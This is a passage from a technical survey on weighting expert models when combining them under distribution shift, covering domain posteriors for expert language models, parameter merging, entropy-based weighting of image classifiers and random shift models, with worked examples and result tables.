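The likelihood p_k(x_<t) is the product of the probabilities that expert k assigned to each token so far. Multiplying it by expert k's prior and normalizing across experts gives the input-level weights for a joint mixture, with the prior as the mixture proportions. Mansour and colleagues needed separate density models, but a language model provides both the density and the prediction.

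*Branch-Train-Merge* (Li, Gururangan and colleagues, 2022) applies the formula to completely separate models and averages their output probabilities. In DEMix, the experts are only the feedforward layers of a single network, and their outputs are combined inside each layer using the weights.

Suppose that a medical and a legal expert process the phrase "discharge of the", with a prior of 0.5 each and these invented probabilities:

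| Expert | "discharge" | "of" | "the" | Whole phrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 0.002 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.00012 |
| Legal | 0.001 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.00020 |

The medical expert's weight is 0.00012 / 0.00032 = 0.375, so the legal expert's is 0.625. If the medical expert gives "patient" a probability of 0.30 as the next word and the legal expert gives it 0.02, the combined probability is 0.375 × 0.30 + 0.625 × 0.02 = 0.125. If the next word is "patient", the medical expert's likelihood becomes 0.000036 and the legal expert's becomes 0.000004, so the medical expert's weight rises to 0.9.

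Gururangan and colleagues compare three priors. The uniform prior gives every domain the same probability. The updating prior is an average of the posteriors from earlier passages of the test text, weighted towards recent passages. The cached prior is the same kind of average, but the analyst computes it beforehand from a sample of the test domain (100 sequences of 1,024 tokens) and then keeps it fixed. With a cached prior of 0.8 for the medical domain, the medical expert's weight in the example would be 0.71 before "patient" appears and 0.97 afterwards.

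Averaging posteriors to obtain a prior resembles the EM step that estimates mixture proportions from an environment classifier, but its memory is much shorter. With a decay factor of 0.3, which worked well in most settings, the most recent sequence has 70 per cent of the weight in the average, and the three most recent together have 97 per cent.

### Scoring experts on the text itself

An expert language model, unlike a hospital's risk model, has already predicted every token in the context, and the likelihood it assigned to those tokens measures how well it predicted them.

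This leads to a guarantee that needs no assumption about where the document came from. When the analyst multiplies the combined probabilities over a whole document, each denominator cancels the previous numerator, which leaves

Π_t p(x_t | x_<t) = Σ_k π_k p_k(document) ≥ π_k p_k(document) for every k

Taking logarithms shows that the total loss exceeds that of the best expert by at most log(1/π_k), where π_k is that expert's prior weight. With eight experts and a uniform prior, this bound is log 8, or about 2.08, for the whole document, which is about 0.002 per token for a document of 1,000 tokens. The argument applies to averages of output probabilities, as in Branch-Train-Merge, but not exactly to DEMix, which combines experts inside the network.

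Even the best expert may predict poorly if no domain resembles the document. The weights can also be slow to adjust when the topic changes. If each token is 10 per cent more probable under the medical expert than under the legal expert, the odds in favour of the medical expert are about 13,800 to 1 after 100 tokens. If the document then turns to a legal dispute and favours the legal expert by the same margin, the weights take another 100 tokens to become equal again.

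### Results on unseen domains

Gururangan and colleagues trained DEMix on eight domains, including news, court opinions, medical papers, Reddit comments and Amazon reviews. They tested it on eight others, including tweets, contracts, computer code and papers about COVID-19. The table gives the average perplexity on the unseen domains. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token, so a value of 20 corresponds to choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. The model sizes count parameters per processor, and the DEMix models have more in total.

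| Model | 125 million | 1.3 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Single model, equal text from each domain | 25.3 | 17.1 |
| Best single DEMix expert for each test domain | 28.8 | 21.1 |
| DEMix, equal weights | 27.2 | 20.1 |
| DEMix, uniform prior | 24.5 | 18.7 |
| DEMix, updating prior | 21.9 | 17.1 |
| DEMix, cached prior | 21.4 | 17.0 |

The posterior weights did much better than equal weights at both sizes. At the larger size, however, DEMix did no better than the single model, and matched it only with a prior based on other text from the same domain. With a uniform prior, the weights depended on the current context alone, and DEMix did worse than the single model.

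The weights mostly followed the subject matter. For papers on language processing, most of the weight went to the computer science expert. For restaurant reviews, most went to the experts for product reviews, web pages and Reddit. Computer code had no expert of its own, and most of its weight went to the web expert.

Branch-Train-Merge first trains one model on mixed text in a seed phase, then trains copies of it separately, each on one domain. With 1.3 billion parameters per expert and the same total training computation, Li and colleagues measured a perplexity of 16.3 on the unseen domains, compared with 17.6 for DEMix and 18.4 for a single model. The ensemble had 10.4 billion parameters, but size alone doesn't explain its lead, because eight models trained on random splits of the same text had a worse perplexity of 20.4.

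Together, 64 experts matched the performance of a single model of 1.3 billion parameters, using about 40 per cent as much training computation. The posterior was concentrated on a few experts. For tweets about COVID-19, for example, the Twitter expert had a weight of 0.48 and a news expert 0.29. Using only the eight experts with the largest weights made almost no difference to perplexity.

Ersoy, Kolehmainen and Andrade (2025), in *HDEE*, used the same posterior with experts that differed in size or training length. Unlike Gururangan and colleagues, they found that a uniform prior worked better than a cached one. Their experts were small, with at most 135 million parameters. The choice of prior matters mainly for the first few tokens, because a long context can outweigh it. At odds of 13,800 to 1, changing the prior from 0.5 to 0.8 hardly affects the weights.

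### Weights from distances to clusters

The domain posterior requires every expert to process the context, and the cached prior also requires a sample from the test domain. *Scaling Expert Language Models with Unsupervised Domain Discovery* (Gururangan, Li and colleagues, 2023) describes a method that avoids both requirements and does not need source labels, which large web collections often lack. The method represents each document by its word frequencies, with less weight on common words, and compresses these frequencies into an embedding, a list of 100 numbers. It then clusters the documents into groups of equal size and trains one expert on each.

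The weight on expert k falls with the distance from the embedding h of the current context to the cluster's centre c_k:

w_k ∝ exp(−‖h − c_k‖² / T)

A small T concentrates the weight on the nearest clusters. The method keeps only the k largest weights (the "top k") and rescales them to add up to 1. With T = 0.1, the value used in most experiments, squared distances of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 give weights of 0.71, 0.26 and 0.04. Keeping the top two rescales their weights to 0.73 and 0.27, and the third expert doesn't have to run.

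These weights no longer depend on how well each expert predicted the context. Unlike Guo and colleagues, Gururangan and colleagues did not train their distance on held-out domains.

With 168 billion tokens of web text or academic papers, 16 clusters gave the lowest perplexity, and two to four active experts did about as well as all 16. On web text, 16 experts of 1.3 billion parameters, with four active at a time, matched a single model of 6.7 billion parameters and took 3.5 times less computation to train. The test documents came from the same collections as the training text, so these results don't show how the weights perform in an unseen domain.

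The difference between similarity and accuracy mattered when the outcome was a label instead of the next word. Gururangan and colleagues tested the models on six tasks, such as classifying the topic or sentiment of a text, with eight labelled examples in each prompt. Sixteen experts averaged 69.9 per cent accuracy, compared with 66.2 per cent for a single model of 1.3 billion parameters. Choosing experts by their performance on labelled examples worked even better than choosing them by cluster. The text is only a covariate in these tasks, so an expert that predicts its wording well may still classify it poorly.

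### Averaging parameters instead of predictions

An ensemble runs every active expert for each new token. Averaging the experts' parameters produces a single model, θ* = Σ_k w_k θ_k, which takes no more compute to run than one expert. Parameter averaging requires all experts to have the same architecture, whereas predictions can be averaged across models of different sizes.

The two averages nearly agree if the experts have stayed close to a common starting point θ_0. Write expert k's parameters as θ_0 + δ_k and its output as f(x; θ_0 + δ_k). For small δ_k, the output changes almost linearly:

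f(x; θ_0 + Σ_k w_k δ_k) ≈ f(x; θ_0) + Σ_k w_k ∇f(x; θ_0)·δ_k ≈ Σ_k w_k f(x; θ_0 + δ_k)

The left side is the output of the averaged model, and the right side is the average of the outputs. For a model that is linear in its parameters, they are equal. Otherwise the leading term in the gap is

−½ Σ_k w_k (δ_k − δ̄)ᵀ H (δ_k − δ̄)

where δ̄ is the weighted average of the δ_k and H is the matrix of second derivatives. Doubling the distances between the experts therefore roughly quadruples the gap.

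A model with parameters a and b that outputs abx for input x shows both cases. Experts with (a, b) = (1.2, 1) and (1, 1.2) both output 1.2x, and their parameter average, (1.1, 1.1), outputs 1.21x. Experts with (1, 1) and (−1, −1) both output x, but their parameter average, (0, 0), outputs zero for every input.

Li and colleagues observed similar failures in language models. When they omitted the seed phase, averaging the experts' parameters gave perplexities in the thousands, even though all the experts had started from the same random values. A shared starting point is not enough if the experts' parameters then diverge too far. Shi, Bhagia and colleagues (2025) also found in *FlexOlmo* that experts trained freely on their own data diverged too much to merge easily, even when they started from the same trained model.

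With the seed phase, the choice of weights became important. On the eight training domains, at 1.3 billion parameters per expert, Li and colleagues obtained these perplexities:

| Combination | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| Single model trained on all domains | 14.2 |
| Parameter average, equal weights | 18.0 |
| Expert with the largest posterior weight | 13.8 |
| Parameter average, posterior weights | 13.4 |
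| Average of predictions, posterior weights | 13.0 |

Averaging the models' parameters with posterior weights recovered two-thirds of the ensemble's advantage over the single model without extra computation per token. However, the weights were fixed for each domain, so the averaged model could not adapt to individual documents.

### Merging experts for each prompt

*Local Mixtures of Experts* (Bertolissi, Hübotter and colleagues, 2025) introduces test-time model merging, which combines models into a new one for each prompt. It approximates, with less compute, test-time training, which fine-tunes a model on the training documents most similar to the prompt before it responds.

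Before any prompt arrives, they divide the training documents into clusters, usually 100, and train a LoRA adapter on each. An adapter is a small set of changes to a model's weights. For each prompt, the method then proceeds as follows:

1. Compute the prompt's embedding φ* and compare it with each cluster's average embedding φ_k, with all embeddings scaled to length 1.
2. Set the weights proportional to exp(φ_k·φ*/β), where β controls how concentrated they are.
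3. Drop weights below a threshold, typically 0.01, and rescale the rest.
4. Add the weighted sum of the remaining adapters to the base model, then generate text with the result.

Because the embeddings have length 1, these weights decline with squared distance as in the cluster ensemble, apart from the cut-off. Bertolissi and colleagues point out that a cluster's average can be misleading. For example, documents at −1 and 1 on a line average 0, which matches a prompt at 0 perfectly although neither document is close to it. In their experiments, using distances to individual documents instead of cluster averages lowered perplexity only slightly, from 7.67 to 7.63.

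They tested the method on two small base models, Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen2.5-1.5B. They set the weights using the first 50 tokens of each Wikipedia article, or the first 200 of each Python file, and tested on the remaining text. The table gives perplexities with up to ten active experts.

| Method | Llama, Wikipedia | Llama, Python | Qwen, Wikipedia | Qwen, Python |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 8.674 | 2.611 | 8.570 | 2.335 |
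| One model fine-tuned on the collection | 7.849 | 2.581 | 7.702 | 2.317 |
| Averaged parameters | 7.510 | 2.492 | 7.080 | 2.287 |
| Averaged predictions | 7.509 | 2.464 | 7.061 | 2.257 |
| Test-time training | 7.559 | 2.441 | 7.231 | 2.177 |

On Wikipedia, averaging parameters worked almost as well as averaging predictions, and both did better than test-time training. Bertolissi and colleagues suggest that this is because each adapter learned from thousands of documents, while test-time training used only 100. On Python code, merging achieved 70 per cent of test-time training's improvement over the base model with Llama, but 30 per cent with Qwen.

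Merging ten adapters took about 115 milliseconds, roughly the time it takes to generate 20 tokens, while test-time training took about 15 seconds. An ensemble avoids this initial delay but takes longer to generate each token. The main drawback of merging is storage, since each Llama adapter takes up 172 megabytes and 100 of them take up about 17 gigabytes.

The choice of weights clearly affected performance. On Wikipedia, combining several experts with equal weights was no better than using the closest one. Weighting experts by their confidence, a signal more common in image classification, worked about as well as weighting them by embedding similarity but required running every expert. Increasing the number of experts from 100 to 1,000 did not improve performance further.

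The test documents were held out from the same clusters used to train the adapters, so every prompt had a suitable expert. Most of the results measure how well the models continue a text. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions from many subjects, merging raised accuracy only from 48.1 to 49.0 per cent.

### Merging and routing in 2026

Experts still interfere with each other when their parameters are combined in a fixed average. *SMAT* (2026) reports an average score of 89.3 for separate experts fine-tuned from CLIP, an image and text model, but 67.2 after plain averaging of their weights. Training the experts with merging in mind raised the average over five merging methods from 70.9 to 74.5, still far below the separate experts. In *Continual Model Routing in Evolving Model Hubs* (2026), performance fell as more LoRA adapters were merged, both with simple averaging and with two methods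 designed to reduce interference.

*LiST* (2026) first finds adapters related to the target task, then searches for the best weights for combining them on each input, without labels or further training of the adapters. The method outperformed fixed merging on language and multimodal tasks and was more robust on unseen tasks.

Other methods use a mixture of experts, in which a small component inside the network, called a router, chooses which feedforward layers, or experts, process each token. In FlexOlmo, Shi and colleagues train each expert alongside a frozen public model, which keeps the experts compatible. The router compares each token's internal representation with a vector for each expert, initially the average embedding of documents from that expert's domain. Over 31 tasks, FlexOlmo did 10.1 per cent better on average than earlier merging methods such as averaging parameters or predictions.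 Shi and colleagues attribute the improvement to using different experts for different tokens and layers.

Fanì and Ersoy (2026), in *Training-Free Dynamic Upcycling of Expert Language Models*, build such a model from finished experts. They average the attention layers and other shared parts but keep each expert's feedforward layers separate. Each router is a linear environment classifier that predicts a token's domain from its internal representation. Ridge regression, a penalised form of least squares, gives its coefficients in a single calculation:

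W = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹ XᵀY

Here X contains the token representations, Y their domain labels, and λ the strength of the penalty. The router requires text with known domains but no gradient training. Adding or removing a domain only involves adding or subtracting its contributions to XᵀX and XᵀY. On one set of reasoning tasks, the combined model averaged 104 per cent of the performance of each domain's own expert. With further training on data from all the domains, a version built from 9-billion-parameter experts reached 109.9 per cent, compared with 86.5 per cent for the best alternative.

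*Train Separately, Merge Together* (2026) extends modular training to the later stages of model development, with separate experts for skills such as mathematics, coding and tool use. In tests with different numbers of active experts, its method, BAR, did better overall than Branch-Train-Mix, an earlier way of joining experts into one network, except when three experts were active.

These routers can use different experts within a sentence, which a weight for the whole document cannot do. But they choose experts by similarity or learned domain membership, not by how well each expert has predicted the text so far, so the guarantee for the domain posterior doesn't apply to them.

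## Weighting image classifiers by their confidence on test inputs

A hospital may share a trained image classifier but not the scans it was trained on, because of privacy rules or because nobody kept them. An analyst who has only such classifiers can't estimate the environments' densities, train an environment classifier or hold out a labelled environment to test the weights. Unlike a language model, which assigns a probability to its input text, an ordinary image classifier assigns no probability to the image itself. The analyst can therefore judge the classifiers only by how they behave on the test images, usually measured by their confidence.

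For each image, a classifier outputs a probability p_c for each of C classes. The entropy of this output is

H(p) = −Σ_c p_c log p_c

The entropy of a classifier's predicted probabilities is zero when one class has all the probability and log C when all C classes are equally probable, so low entropy means high confidence. Weighting by confidence assumes that hospital A's classifier should be unsure about images unlike hospital A's. For the related task of adapting a single model, *WISE-ATTA* (2026) states the premise that many shifts mainly lower a model's confidence without changing the class it predicts.

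### Confident on each image, varied across images

Ahmed, Raychaudhuri and colleagues (2021), in *Unsupervised Multi-source Domain Adaptation Without Access to Source Data*, proposed DECISION, which learns a population-level weight α_k for each classifier. It averages the classifiers' raw class scores s_k(x) with these weights and converts the result into probabilities:

p(x) = softmax(Σ_k α_k s_k(x))

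With p̄ for the average of p(x) over the test images, DECISION minimises

E_T[H(p(x))] − H(p̄) + ρ L_pl

The first term is small when the combined predictions are confident on each image. It reflects the assumption that images of one class form a cluster, with few images near the boundaries between classes. Predicting the same class with certainty for every image would minimize this term but be useless. The variety term, H(p̄), rules this out because it is zero for such predictions and largest when all classes are equally common among the predictions.

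The last term, with strength ρ, is the cross-entropy against pseudo-labels, which are guesses that stand in for the missing labels. DECISION produces them as follows:

1. For each classifier and class, average the features of all test images, weighting each image by its predicted probability of that class. This gives a centre for the class.
2. Average the classifiers' centres with the weights α_k.
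3. Label each image with the class of the nearest centre.
4. Recompute the centres from these labels and label the images once more.

DECISION adjusts the networks that extract the features as well as the weights, and keeps only each classifier's final layer fixed.

Ahmed and colleagues prove that if the test population is a mixture of the environments and each classifier h_k is the best possible one for its own environment, the distribution-weighted rule with z = λ does at least as well on the test population as any single classifier h_j. By the convexity argument, the rule's loss is at most Σ_k λ_k L_k(h_k), where L_k is the loss in environment k. Since h_k does at least as well as h_j in environment k, this sum is at most Σ_k λ_k L_k(h_j), which is the loss of h_j in the test population.

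However, that rule uses input-level weights, while DECISION's weights are the same for every image. To get from the rule to constant weights, Ahmed and colleagues assume that each environment's density is constant over the test images. This assumption rules out the differences between environments that make input-level weights necessary.

### How much the weights contributed

The benchmarks, now several years old, treat each collection of images in turn as the test population. The table gives average accuracy in per cent. The comparison models come from SHOT, which adapts one model at a time with similar losses. Picking the best of them requires test labels.

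| Data set | Best adapted model | Equal average of adapted models | DECISION |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 94.3 | 85.8 | 94.0 |
| Office | 90.9 | 89.3 | 91.1 |
| Office-Home | 73.5 | 74.3 | 75.5 |
| Office-Caltech | 97.7 | 97.0 | 98.0 |

DECISION outperformed the equal average by the most where some models were very poor. On photographed house numbers, the best adapted model reached 83.5 per cent accuracy and the worst 29.5 per cent. An equal average of the adapted models reached 58.3 per cent, and DECISION reached 82.6 per cent.

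Most of the improvement elsewhere came from adapting the networks. When Ahmed and colleagues froze the networks on Office-Home and learned only the weights, accuracy rose from 69.2 per cent with equal weights to 70.2 per cent. The pseudo-labels also mattered more than confidence. On Office, accuracy was 88.0 per cent with the entropy term alone, 88.9 per cent with entropy and variety together, and 90.5 per cent with pseudo-labels alone.

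Training on more images doesn't remove the error caused by wrong pseudo-labels. *On Balancing Bias and Variance in Unsupervised Multi-Source-Free Domain Adaptation* (Shen, Bu and Wornell, 2023) bounds the error of a model trained on n pseudo-labelled images by the sum of a term that shrinks as 1/√n and a term that depends on how far the pseudo-labels' distribution is from the true one. The second term becomes infinite if the pseudo-labels give any probability to a class that is impossible for an image. Shen and colleagues therefore pseudo-label only a selected subset of the images.

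### A confidently wrong classifier

Suppose half the scans at a new hospital show a disease. Classifier A assigns its predicted class a probability of 0.80 on every scan and is right 80 per cent of the time. Classifier B assigns its predicted class 0.99 but is right only 60 per cent of the time, perhaps because the new scanner's images differ from those it was trained on. Both predict the disease for half the scans.

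A simple rule weights each classifier in proportion to the inverse of its average entropy. *The Mean is the Mirage* (Ambekar, Nasirigerdeh and colleagues, 2026) uses this rule to combine models from several clinics. The table shows the results of applying it to A's and B's predictions, both with B's original confidence and with B's confidence corrected to match its accuracy.

| B's confidence | Entropy of A | Entropy of B | Weight on A | Weight on B | Accuracy of the average (%) |
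|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.500 | 0.056 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 60 |
| 0.60 | 0.500 | 0.673 | 0.57 | 0.43 | 80 |

In the first row, whenever the classifiers disagree, B's class gets a probability of 0.90 × 0.99 + 0.10 × 0.20 = 0.91, so the average picks B's class. It would still do so with equal weights, which give B's class 0.595. The average picks A's class only if B's weight is below 0.38.

The first two terms of DECISION's objective put all the weight on B. Both classifiers predict each class equally often, so the variety term is log 2 for any weights. The entropy is lowest for B alone. Pseudo-labels could correct the weighting only if the features group the scans by disease rather than by some irrelevant property.

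### When confidence tracks accuracy

Confidence is a reliable guide if every classifier is calibrated on the test population, meaning that a share p_c of the images given probabilities p belongs to class c. The expected cross-entropy on these images is then −Σ_c p_c log p_c, which is the entropy of p, so an analyst can compute each classifier's loss without labels. In the example, A's entropy and loss are both 0.50, but B's entropy of 0.056 is far below its loss of 1.85.

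Calibration in the training environment isn't enough. B may have been perfectly calibrated at its own hospital but be miscalibrated at the new one, and correcting its confidence would normally require labels from the new hospital. Even without perfect calibration there, the ranking of the classifiers is correct if the gap between loss and entropy differs between classifiers by less than their entropies do. Overconfidence therefore doesn't harm the ranking if all the classifiers are overconfident to a similar degree.

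The variety term favours predictions that are evenly divided among the classes. Suppose that only 10 per cent of the scans show the disease. A perfect classifier has an entropy of zero and a variety of 0.325, so the first two terms of the objective add up to −0.325. A classifier that confidently finds the disease in half of the scans scores −0.693, which counts as better even though at least 40 per cent of its predictions are wrong.

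An analyst who knows the class frequencies q can replace −H(p̄) with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from q to p̄, Σ_c p̄_c log(p̄_c / q_c). For equally common classes, this changes the objective only by a constant. In the example with 10 per cent disease, the perfect classifier scores 0 and the other one 0.51, so the objective ranks them correctly. But even correct frequencies constrain only the class totals, and Classifier B in the earlier example predicted the disease at exactly the right rate but in the wrong scans.

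### Updating the weights as the population drifts

DECISION needs the whole test set at once, but a car's camera, for instance, supplies images continuously while the weather changes. Ahmed, Niloy and colleagues, in *CONTRAST*, presented in 2024, choose new weights for every batch of 128 images:

1. Compare the batch with each model's training data. Many image networks store the mean and standard deviation of their internal features from training. CONTRAST computes the same statistics for the batch, measures their KL divergence from the stored ones, and gives closer models larger starting weights.
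2. Adjust the weights in five gradient steps that lower the average entropy of the combined predictions. There is no variety term.
3. Predict the classes of the batch with these weights.
4. Adapt only the model with the largest weight to the batch, using an existing method for single models.

The stored statistics mean that some information about the training inputs survives in the model even when the data are gone.

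The starting weights matter because of the shape of the objective. CONTRAST averages the models' probabilities, and entropy is concave in those probabilities, so the entropy of the average is never lower than the average of the entropies. The minimum is therefore always at a single model, the one with the lowest average entropy. The true cross-entropy is convex in the weights, and a blend may minimise it. Running the entropy minimisation to the end would discard that blend, even if every model were calibrated.

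The main experiment used four models, trained on clean, snowy, foggy and frosty versions of CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. The test images covered 15 kinds of corruption, presented one after another. The table gives average error rates in per cent for three methods of adapting single models. Picking the best model for each corruption requires test labels.

| Adaptation method | Best single model for each corruption | With CONTRAST |
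|---|---|---|
| Tent | 68.2 | 37.1 |
| EATA | 39.9 | 34.2 |
| CoTTA | 38.5 | 34.4 |

On foggy images, the fog model had an average weight of 0.78. When Ahmed, Niloy and colleagues based the starting weights on entropy instead of the stored statistics, the error with Tent rose from 37.1 to 53.6 per cent. The two versions had similar errors on the first corruption (42.2 and 42.7 per cent), but on the last their errors were 49.9 and 88.7 per cent. According to the paper, entropy gives nearly equal starting weights, and the search then converges too slowly. The growing gap also suggests that mistakes accumulate, because only the model with the largest weight is updated.

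DECISION had an error of 93.3 per cent on the same sequence, because 128 images are far too few to form clusters for 100 classes. CONTRAST assumes that all the images in a batch come from one distribution.

### Disagreement between a general model and a specialist

Confidence can also set a different weight for each image. In *DaWin*, Oh, Li and colleagues (2024) average the parameters of a general image model and a version fine-tuned on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. To estimate the possible gain, they first used the true labels to give more weight to the model with the lower loss on each image. Average accuracy on five altered versions of ImageNet was 60.6 per cent, compared with 51.0 for a fixed average and 48.5 for the better single model. Part of that gain is unattainable in practice, because these weights depend on the true labels. Without labels, DaWin gives more weight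 to the model whose prediction has lower entropy, which improved accuracy on the altered images by 4.5 per cent over the strongest alternative.

Entropy alone cannot distinguish two confident models that agree from two that contradict each other. Imam, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *T³*, therefore use the Jensen–Shannon divergence between a general model's prediction p_G and a specialist's prediction p_S:

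I(x) = H((p_G + p_S)/2) − ½[H(p_G) + H(p_S)]

I(x) is zero when the two models' predictions are identical and at most log 2. The specialist's weight is 1/(1 + e^(−I(x))), which ranges from 0.5 when the models agree to 0.67 when they disagree completely. T³ then adds 0.5 to this weight if the specialist's entropy is below 0.05. Otherwise, it subtracts 0.5 if the general model's entropy is below 0.05. With two classes, a specialist that gives a probability of 0.995 to the wrong one therefore gets all the weight, whatever the general model predicts.

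The general model was CLIP, and each specialist was a copy of it fine-tuned on one medical data set. The table shows percentage accuracy, averaged over images from another data set and two kinds of corruption. In these results, T³ uses one average weight per batch of 32 images.

| Type of image | General model | Specialist | Fixed equal average of parameters | T³ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blood cells | 13.3 | 61.2 | 15.4 | 61.4 |
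| Breast imaging | 54.7 | 68.6 | 63.7 | 68.9 |
| Photographs of the retina | 55.1 | 43.6 | 55.4 | 55.8 |
| Retinal cross-sections | 29.1 | 46.6 | 32.8 | 46.6 |
| Average | 38.1 | 55.0 | 41.8 | 58.2 |

Almost all of T³'s lead over the specialists comes from photographs of the retina, where the general model was better. Choosing the better of the two models for each type of image would have given an average of 57.9 per cent. T³ matched that choice without labels but gained little from blending the two models.

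It is unclear how much the disagreement measure contributed. Imam and colleagues report that the adjustment for very low entropy improves average accuracy by at most 0.4 points. But without that adjustment, their formula keeps the specialist's weight between 0.5 and 0.67, close to its weight in the fixed average, which did much worse. Their comparison with DaWin is also doubtful, because the entropy ratio they print gives more weight to the less confident model, the reverse of DaWin's rule.

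### Methods from 2026

Ambekar and colleagues extend confidence weighting to several specialist models, using their inverse-entropy rule to merge the models' parameters for each batch. The final layers differ most between clinics, so they get separate weights, which also depend on whether predictions stay stable when the images are slightly altered. With the smaller of two networks, this method averaged 74.2 per cent accuracy across five medical and four other data sets, compared with 72.4 per cent for an equal average of predictions. The gain was 1.1 points on the medical data and 2.8 on the rest.

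The method also worked on very uneven batches, such as 29 of 32 images from one class, where a variety term would have been misleading. Ambekar and colleagues list the reliance on entropy under severe shifts as a limitation. *LoRAccord* (2026) gives an example of entropy working poorly. AdaMerging, which learns merging weights by minimising entropy, lost most of the specialists' advantage on house numbers and traffic signs.

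Researchers who adapt single models have run into the same difficulty. According to *Dual Strategies for Test-Time Adaptation* (2026), they first learned to ignore images with high-entropy predictions, then found that some low-entropy predictions were unreliable too. *MIRA* (2026) makes small random changes to a network's last layer and gives less weight to images whose predictions are sensitive to them. This can identify fragile predictions, but a prediction that is wrong for a systematic reason, such as a scanner artefact, may remain stable.

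*Distilling Image Prototypes for Guided Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) compares an image's features with a compact summary of the training images and lowers the confidence if they are far apart. That would help with classifier B if the new scans were unlike its training images, but each hospital would have to supply such a summary along with its model.

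## Matching covariate averages across US states and human tissues

The shared-conditional assumption allows the covariates to change in any way between populations, but requires patients with the same covariates to have the same risk. Jeong and Rothenhäusler instead assume that everything changes slightly and at random from one population to the next. Two hospitals may differ in who refers patients to them, how staff fill in forms and which drugs are in stock. Each difference is minor, but together they affect both covariates and outcomes. The analyst can then use the observed gaps between covariate averages to gauge the size of the unobserved gap between average outcomes.

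### Random changes to small cells

The random shift model divides all combinations of covariates and outcomes into m cells that are equally probable in the test population. One cell might contain women in their sixties with high blood pressure who survive, and another might contain similar women who die. Each environment k has a random positive weight W_jk for every cell j, with a mean of 1. The cell's probability in environment k is its probability in the test population multiplied by this weight, then rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1. Because patients with the same covariates are in different cells depending on whether they survive, both the mix of patients and the risk of death for given covariates vary between environments.

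Now take any function φ(x, y), such as a patient's age or an indicator for death. Let φ_j be its average in cell j minus its average in the whole test population. The gap between environment k and the test population is then

E_k[φ] − E_T[φ] ≈ (1/m) Σ_j (W_jk − 1) φ_j

This is an average of many small independent terms with mean zero, so it is approximately normal. Its variance is s_kk Var_T(φ) / m, where s_kk is the variance of environment k's weights. Jeong and Rothenhäusler call this result the distributional central limit theorem.

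Suppose that s_kk / m is 0.01. The average of any function in environment k then typically differs from its average in the test population by a tenth of the function's standard deviation. If 20 per cent of the test patients are older, the indicator for being older has a standard deviation of 0.4, so the share of older patients in environment k typically differs from 20 per cent by 4 percentage points. If 10 per cent of the test patients die, the indicator for death has a standard deviation of 0.3, so the death rate in environment k typically differs from 10 per cent by 3 points.

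Jeong and Rothenhäusler show that the variance of the shift in a group's average outcome is inversely proportional to the group's share of the population. If outcomes are equally variable in the group and the whole population, the typical shift for a group that makes up 4 per cent of patients is five times as large as for the whole population.

Importance weighting is also poorly suited to this model. The density ratio jumps irregularly from cell to cell, so weights for individual samples can be unstable. Even weights based on the correct ratio of covariate densities would not correct the random changes in risk.

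The size of the gaps depends on the number of cells, not the number of patients, so collecting more data from the same hospital does not shrink them. Lyubarskaja and Rothenhäusler (2025), in *Random Unbiased Perturbations in Nonparametric Regression*, give a formula for a related model in which only P(y | x) changes at random. With n patients and a shift of strength τ, the effective sample size is n / (1 + nτ). For τ = 0.01, 1,000 patients give an effective sample size of about 91, and it stays below 100 however many patients are added. The covariates in that model have the same distribution everywhere, so comparing them would reveal nothing about the strength of the shift. Jeong and Rothenhäusler's model links covariates and outcomes by assuming that the random changes affect both equally.

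### One matrix for covariates and outcomes

The cell weights of two environments can be correlated. For example, if hospitals A and B belong to the same chain, a kind of patient that is unusually common at A may also be unusually common at B. If their cell weights have covariance s_AB, the gaps of A and B for the same function have covariance s_AB Var_T(φ) / m.

Let Σ, written without a subscript, be the K × K matrix of these variances and covariances. For three environments it contains six different numbers, and these describe the gaps in the average of every function of the covariates and outcomes. If the analyst combines the environments' averages with weights β_k that add up to 1, the variance of the remaining gap is

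(βᵀΣβ) × Var_T(φ) / m

The factor βᵀΣβ depends on the weights but not on the function. Whichever weights make it smallest are therefore best for every covariate average and also for the average outcome:

β* = argmin βᵀΣβ, subject to β_k ≥ 0 and Σ_k β_k = 1

The same weights are best for fitting a predictor. For models that depend smoothly on a fixed number of parameters, Jeong and Rothenhäusler prove that weighting the environments' training losses by β makes the expected excess loss in the test population proportional to βᵀΣβ.

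For two environments with variances a and b and covariance c, setting the derivative to zero gives

β_A = (b − c) / (a + b − 2c)

If the shifts in A and B are independent with variances 1 and 4, the weights are 0.8 and 0.2. The combined variance is 0.8² × 1 + 0.2² × 4 = 0.8, which is lower than the variance of 1 for A alone, so including B helps even though its variance is higher. Equal weights would give a variance of 1.25, which is worse than using A alone. The table shows how the covariance changes these results.

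| Covariance of the shifts | Weight on A | Weight on B | Combined variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.71 | 0.29 | 0.43 |
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 0.5 | 0.875 | 0.125 | 0.94 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

An environment's weight thus depends on both its resemblance to the test population and how much its errors differ from those of the other environments. B is equally dissimilar to the test population in every row, but it helps only to the extent that its errors differ from A's. When the covariance is above 1, the best weight on B would be negative, so the constraint sets it to zero.

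A covariance of 1 can arise when populations drift over time. Suppose each year's cell weights equal the previous year's plus an independent random change of variance 1, and the test population is next year's patients. The difference between this year's weights and the test population's then has variance 1, and the difference for last year's has variance 2. Their covariance is 1 because both differences include next year's change. All the weight goes to this year's data.

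For populations that differ by location, Jeong and Rothenhäusler suggest that California's cell weights might equal 0.7 times Washington's plus 0.3 times Nevada's, plus noise. The best weights for predicting California are then 0.7 for Washington and 0.3 for Nevada. Without the noise, this relationship is the joint mixture assumption.

The test population may itself be a random variation on some common population. If its shift is independent of the others, it adds the same amount to every entry of Σ, and therefore to βᵀΣβ for any choice of weights. The best weights stay the same, but no combination of environments can bring the variance below that amount.

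### Estimating the weights by regression

The analyst doesn't know Σ but can observe the gaps for functions of the covariates alone. The squared gap for each such function, after scaling to a variance of 1, has an expected value of βᵀΣβ / m. Averaging over many functions gives an estimate of this quantity for any β, and the analyst can look for the β that makes it smallest:

1. Choose L functions of the covariates, called test functions. These can be the covariates themselves or indicators such as "works as a nurse".
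2. Transform the functions so that they are uncorrelated and have a variance of 1, using the pooled data.
3. Compute the average of each function in every environment and in the test population.
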